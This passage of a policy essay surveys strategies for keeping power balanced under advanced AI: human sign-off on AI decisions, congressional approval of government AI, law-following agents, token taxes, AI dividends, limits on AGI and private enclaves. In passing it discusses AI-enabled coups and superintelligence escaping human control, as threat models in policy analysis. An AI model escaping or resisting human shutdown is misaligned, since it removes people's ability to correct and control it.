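California's police-report law also requires an officer to sign to confirm that the facts in an AI-drafted report are correct. This makes the officer responsible for the report, but an officer with too many reports may sign them without reading them, as with benefits decisions.

Other proposals place the human check higher in government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve important government AI systems, roughly as the Senate approves senior officials. The reasoning is that if AI replaces the soldiers and civil servants who now restrain a president, someone else has to do it. With a vote before deployment, the public would at least know that a system existed.

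Much would depend on what counts as "major". American agencies already report hundreds of high-impact AI uses, and Congress could not examine all of them seriously. It would be more manageable to vote only on systems that command force, choose whom to investigate or replace large numbers of officials, which are also the systems a plotter would want. A vote would still be a weak check when the president's party controls Congress.

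*Law-Following AI* proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves. Earlier scholars imagined that programmers would have to translate statutes into computer code, which works only for a few simple rules. Language models can read the law as written, so developers could train agents to follow a much wider range of laws.

Following the law is hardest when the law is in dispute. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's President Yoon insisted that his declaration of martial law was constitutional, and the Constitutional Court did not rule against him until the following April. A law-following robot outside the National Assembly would have had to decide within the hour whether the declaration was lawful. Developers could train agents to stop and wait whenever an order to use force is legally doubtful, which would favour whoever is not using force. Such training wouldn't help against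 a ruler who could quietly retrain the agents, or one whose parliament had already changed the law.

Speed is a problem for all these checks. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that checks and balances built over centuries for human speeds will carry over to AI workforces. If a court takes four months to hear a case, it can't stop a takeover that takes four days. Legislators could require approval before the government takes certain actions, so that a slow review holds up the government rather than the citizen challenging it. Genuine emergencies would need an exception, which would-be dictators would be likely to abuse.

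### AI agents that act for citizens

Citizens could also use AI to strengthen their position relative to the state. Bullock and colleagues imagine personal agents that advocate for each citizen's interests in government decisions. They expect this to lead to more "Pareto-efficient" outcomes, meaning fewer missed chances to make someone better off without hurting anyone else. For example, an agent could read a 900-page planning proposal, find that it would put a bus depot behind its owner's bedroom, and propose a different site to the other residents' agents.

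An agent is only useful in this way if it is loyal to its user. *Keep The Future Human* calls for assistants with a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, to put the user's interests above those of the company that made them. Public bodies, nonprofits or certified companies would provide them. Without such a duty, an agent arguing a citizen's case with the government could report to that government or to an advertiser.

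So far the evidence comes mostly from the courts, where chatbots seem to have led to many more filings but few extra wins for people without lawyers. That may change as models improve, and agents that settle disputes before they reach a judge would reduce the courts' workload.

Even a perfect agent cannot create bargaining power that its owner does not have. Suppose a worker and a company can produce 100 together. Without a deal, the worker can earn 40 elsewhere and the company can make 20. The deal adds 40, and if they split that equally, the worker gets 60. Now suppose AI lets the company make 80 without the worker, who could earn only 5 elsewhere. The deal then adds just 15, and an equal split leaves the worker with 12.5, even if the worker's agent negotiated very well.

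Agents could do more by helping people act together. If every tenant in a building has one, the agents can discover overnight that 180 of the 200 would join a rent strike if the others did. This gives society more power, because finding out who else is willing has always been one of the hardest parts of organising. But a government that could read the agents' messages would learn this just as quickly, so the strategy depends on the privacy tools.

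### Taxing AI and sharing its ownership

If AI takes over most work, governments will need another source of revenue. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud computing providers would first try to verify the token count from outside the model, then fall back on a standard rate for that type of model, and inspect the system itself only if both failed.

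The token tax would be due where people use the AI, not where its maker has its headquarters. Kenya or Peru could therefore collect money from the use of an American model, which they could rarely do by taxing the company's profits. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax above six alternatives, including higher corporation tax and a levy on layoffs caused by automation, because it is easy to audit and less likely to discourage innovation. These ratings are their own judgments, and nobody has tried the tax. They also list taxing models that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem.

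To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers. An accounting firm that replaced 50 clerks with AI agents would therefore pay nothing on the agents' tokens. In this form, the tax would do little to remove AI's tax advantage over human workers, even though removing it is one of the main arguments for robot taxes. It would also raise little at first. If 100 million people each paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 10% tax would bring in $2.4 billion a year, compared with more than $2 trillion from the American federal income tax.

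A bigger tax could also make the state depend on AI the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. That is sensible, but a later government can repeal the tax or spend the proceeds on police robots. The tax strengthens the state, but it helps society only if people can still insist on a share of the revenue.

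Shared ownership gives citizens a somewhat stronger claim. Keep The Future Human suggests that governments invest part of their AI tax revenue in a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to everyone. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982. In 2016 its governor cut the payment to each resident roughly in half, to about $1,000, because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still get a cheque every year, partly because cutting it is so unpopular. A dividend is fairly safe while voters can punish the people who control it, but it doesn't replace that power.

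### Keeping democracies ahead

All these measures could fail if a dictatorship gained a decisive lead in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly, protect its supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition could then use military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive to bring other countries in. Hammond's first recommendation in the Center for Humane Technology's interview is likewise to do whatever it takes to keep the Western lead in chips, models and energy. Hammond also recommends exporting surveillance tools with built-in protections for civil liberties, so that weak states do not buy China's version.

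History partly supports the strategy, since the Soviet Union lost to richer and more inventive rivals. But it mostly strengthens democratic states against foreign ones, and does nothing by itself for the balance of power inside them. The US government, which would lead Amodei's coalition, has already fought Anthropic over the company's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Built-in protections may also be lost when the software is exported. Buyers who run it on their own machines can remove the protections, and those who rent it will worry about being cut off.

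Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, makes a different criticism, that this vision serves the companies. Barkett compared Amodei's essay with one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and found the same pattern in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but prophesies anyway, presents AGI as the next step in history, and admits to risks within a hopeful story. Each also implies that his company is indispensable, without saying outright that it has something to sell. In this account, Amodei's "eternal 1991", a world in which liberal democracy has won for good, needs a firm like Anthropic to bring it about. Barkett's main complaint is that voters cannot hold these companies to account for the future they describe.

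This is a fair reason to read the essays warily, but it does not show that they are wrong. Barkett studied how two texts persuade, not whether a Chinese lead would endanger democracy, and people who profit from a claim are sometimes right. Amodei has since partly addressed the criticism. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he named AI companies as a danger and argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their adversaries. But a country in a race will keep finding reasons to ignore that limit. Aguirre doubts that either side can win, because he thinks superintelligence would escape the control of whichever country built it first.

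### Stopping short of AGI

Aguirre thinks AGI should not be built yet. He argues that an AI system can remain a tool if it has only one or two of three properties: autonomy, generality, and very high capability. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else. He sees the danger in systems that combine all three, so he wants governments to block them, in part by capping the computing power behind them. People would still get what he calls Tool AI, though he concedes that cures for some diseases would arrive later.

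Tool AI could help keep a society in the corridor because people would stay useful. If AI assists biologists, clerks and soldiers instead of replacing them, rulers still need their cooperation, which makes both the intelligence curse and the robot coup much less likely. No other strategy addresses the cause of these risks. But Aguirre expects Tool AI to displace many workers, so it would slow the loss of bargaining power without preventing it.

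In 2025 he said such tools were manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. AI agents can now complete far longer tasks, so that reassurance is already dated. He also wants guarantees, such as a mathematical proof that a human can always switch a system off. AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which helps. But a proof covers only what someone has defined, and "stays under human control" is much harder to define than "stops when this button is pressed".

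Stopping AI development poses the x-ray glasses problem again, with countries and companies in place of neighbours, because each gains by continuing whatever the others do. Some people inside the companies seem to agree. About 1,300 AI company employees have asked the US government to help them pace progress, which would make little sense if each firm could safely slow down alone. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the warning.

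That article favors safety without a slowdown, as its title suggests. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. That dislike may explain some of the support for a ban, but pointing to it does not rebut the argument for one.

The more serious worry is who would enforce it. A worldwide limit needs inspectors with real power, and that could lead towards the global authority that Caplan feared. For now the inspectors could confine themselves to chip factories and large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, and leave people's homes and messages alone. But in Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption* (2023), Hammond predicted that by the 2040s people would be able to train a GPT-5-class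 model on a home computer, and that safety rules which ignore falling costs would probably break down. A pause enforced only at data centres could therefore last perhaps a decade or two, which might be long enough to build some of the other protections.

### Withdrawing into enclaves

If the state fails anyway, people may look after themselves locally. In Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, private cities test waste water for engineered germs and shoot down unauthorised drones with electromagnetic pulses. Hammond does not see this as purely a nightmare, and in the 2023 interview compared it to the competing city-states of Renaissance Italy.

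In Hammond's scenario, life outside the gates is much worse. Rural holdouts risk attack by militias and drug cartels, and people who cannot afford private security rarely leave the city except to travel to another secure zone. Enclaves work because they can exclude people, so some people are left outside. Residents who dislike the rules can leave only if another city will accept them. A resident with no savings whom no employer needs would have little choice.

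Hiding from the state has worked before. James C. Scott, who coined the term "legibility", described how the hill peoples of Southeast Asia stayed out of reach of the valley kingdoms for centuries. By his account, this largely ended after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and telephones made the hills easier to reach. Drones and satellites would make hiding even harder.

A modern enclave usually needs a state's permission. Próspera, a private city on a Honduran island, set its own business rules under a special law. Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating and demanded nearly $11 billion through international arbitration under a treaty between governments, and that treaty turned out to be its best defence. Enclaves may be a reasonable way to survive a collapse, but they are counterproductive as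 a plan for avoiding one, because the people with the most money and skill stop needing the public institutions that everyone else depends on.

### How specific is the Bullock, Hammond and Krier programme?

Bullock and colleagues end with a four-part programme. The technical part consists of privacy tools and research into why AI systems do what they do. The institutional part combines AI with human administrators and adds new regulation and competition policy for powerful private users of AI. For democracy, they suggest digital twins, large online deliberations and continuous feedback from citizens. The fourth part is "anticipatory governance", in which officials use forecasts, scenarios and small experiments to prepare for AGI.

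This programme covers the right subjects but doesn't specify which decisions a human must make, how many people an agency should keep, or who would control access to a government's AI. It also gives no order of priority. Unlike Montana's law, which restricts what a sheriff can buy, it contains no rules that an official could break.

The programme also doesn't deal with conflicts between its parts. Strong privacy tools limit what the state can learn about people, but better public services require records. Human review protects claimants, but it also makes the state fall behind if private companies move at machine speed. In each case, a country has to decide how much of one benefit to give up for the other. The paper argues that the right balance differs from country to country, which makes a universal rulebook unwise, but it could still have worked through the choices for one country, or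 even one agency.

Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and a co-author, starts from the assumption that free markets and democratic government may already hold most of the answers, even in a world with transformative AI. It proposes improving existing institutions step by step instead of designing a final state. This is attractive because untested institutions often fail. But markets and elections have so far worked among people who needed one another, and advanced AI may remove that condition.

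### Hammond's missing Part IV

In the third essay, Hammond promised a fourth on a "constrained AI Leviathan", a state that adapts quickly to AI but stays under control. It seems Hammond never published it. The latest posts Reletter lists for Hammond's newsletter, *Second Best*, are about other subjects, such as AI consciousness and a visit to the United Arab Emirates.

Hammond outlined the idea of a constrained Leviathan in a Future of Life Institute interview in October 2023, a month after the third essay. It means limited government, which Hammond thinks requires a strong state. Since AI spreads faster outside government, officials must adopt it as fast as they can to keep up. A friend of Hammond's worked at the Federal Trade Commission, on a team of 30 that polices competition in the whole American drug industry, and was reading 40,000 of a pharmaceutical executive's emails by hand. A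 language model could have picked out the worst ones, and the executive's lawyers would certainly be using one.

That explains how to strengthen the state but includes little on how to constrain it. Hammond's later proposals have the same gap. In a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond called for stricter oversight of the leading AI laboratories and a "jubilee" that would remove existing regulations in most other sectors. Hammond also proposed that agencies let staff experiment with AI, then write rules based on how they use it, and that members of Congress have AI that can search a thousand-page bill for hidden provisions. Another proposal was for government to copy Community Notes, the system on the social network X that shows a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

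Several of these are good ideas, and the tool for Congress would help the legislature check the executive. The jubilee is riskier because the old rules, though many are obsolete, include the medical privacy and employment laws that limit what companies can learn about people. Hammond also thinks "some kind of surveillance state" is probably inevitable and that the question is what limits it will have, but Part IV, where the answer belongs, doesn't give one.

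Hammond has also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". In the 2023 version, the leading companies would do their most dangerous research together in secure facilities, with Defense Department involvement, while still competing on ordinary products. This would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give a few people with military backing control of the most capable AI, which is one of the routes to a coup. By 2025, Hammond was warning that a secret government site for building AGI would be very dangerous.

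A later interview with Forethought offers two countries as models. Estonia's agencies exchange data through standard software connections, so citizens rarely have to give the state the same information twice. The interview presents the Emirates as a preview of government in a very rich, automated economy. Estonia is a much better model for a free society because it combines a capable digital state with fair elections. The Emirates have no elections that could remove their rulers, and most residents are foreign workers with few rights. One listener also objected that the Emirates are probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of mass killings in Sudan.

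### What each strategy risks

| Strategy | Danger it addresses | Danger it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Changing norms | Blackmail and shame when private lives are exposed | Despotism, if only citizens become transparent |
| Defensive technology | Attacks that frighten people into accepting an AI Leviathan | A weak state, if criminals and tax evaders can hide |
| Structured transparency | Officials who see more than they need | Wider monitoring, because it seems harmless |
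| Legal limits and human approval | Abuse of surveillance, and coups that need few people | A state too slow to govern |
| AI agents for citizens | Society's loss of power | Overloaded courts, and dependence on AI companies |
| Taxes on AI | The loss of revenue from wages | A state that lives on AI as others live on oil |
| Shared ownership | The loss of income from work | Government control over everyone's income |
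| Keeping democracies ahead | Conquest or domination by a dictatorship | An arms race, and too much power for the state and companies at home |
| Stopping short of AGI | Rulers who no longer need their citizens | A powerful global enforcer, or a lead for whoever cheats |
| Faster adoption of AI by government | A state too weak to govern | Despotism, if society does not keep up |
| Private enclaves | The collapse of public services | Techno-feudalism, and the abandonment of everyone outside |
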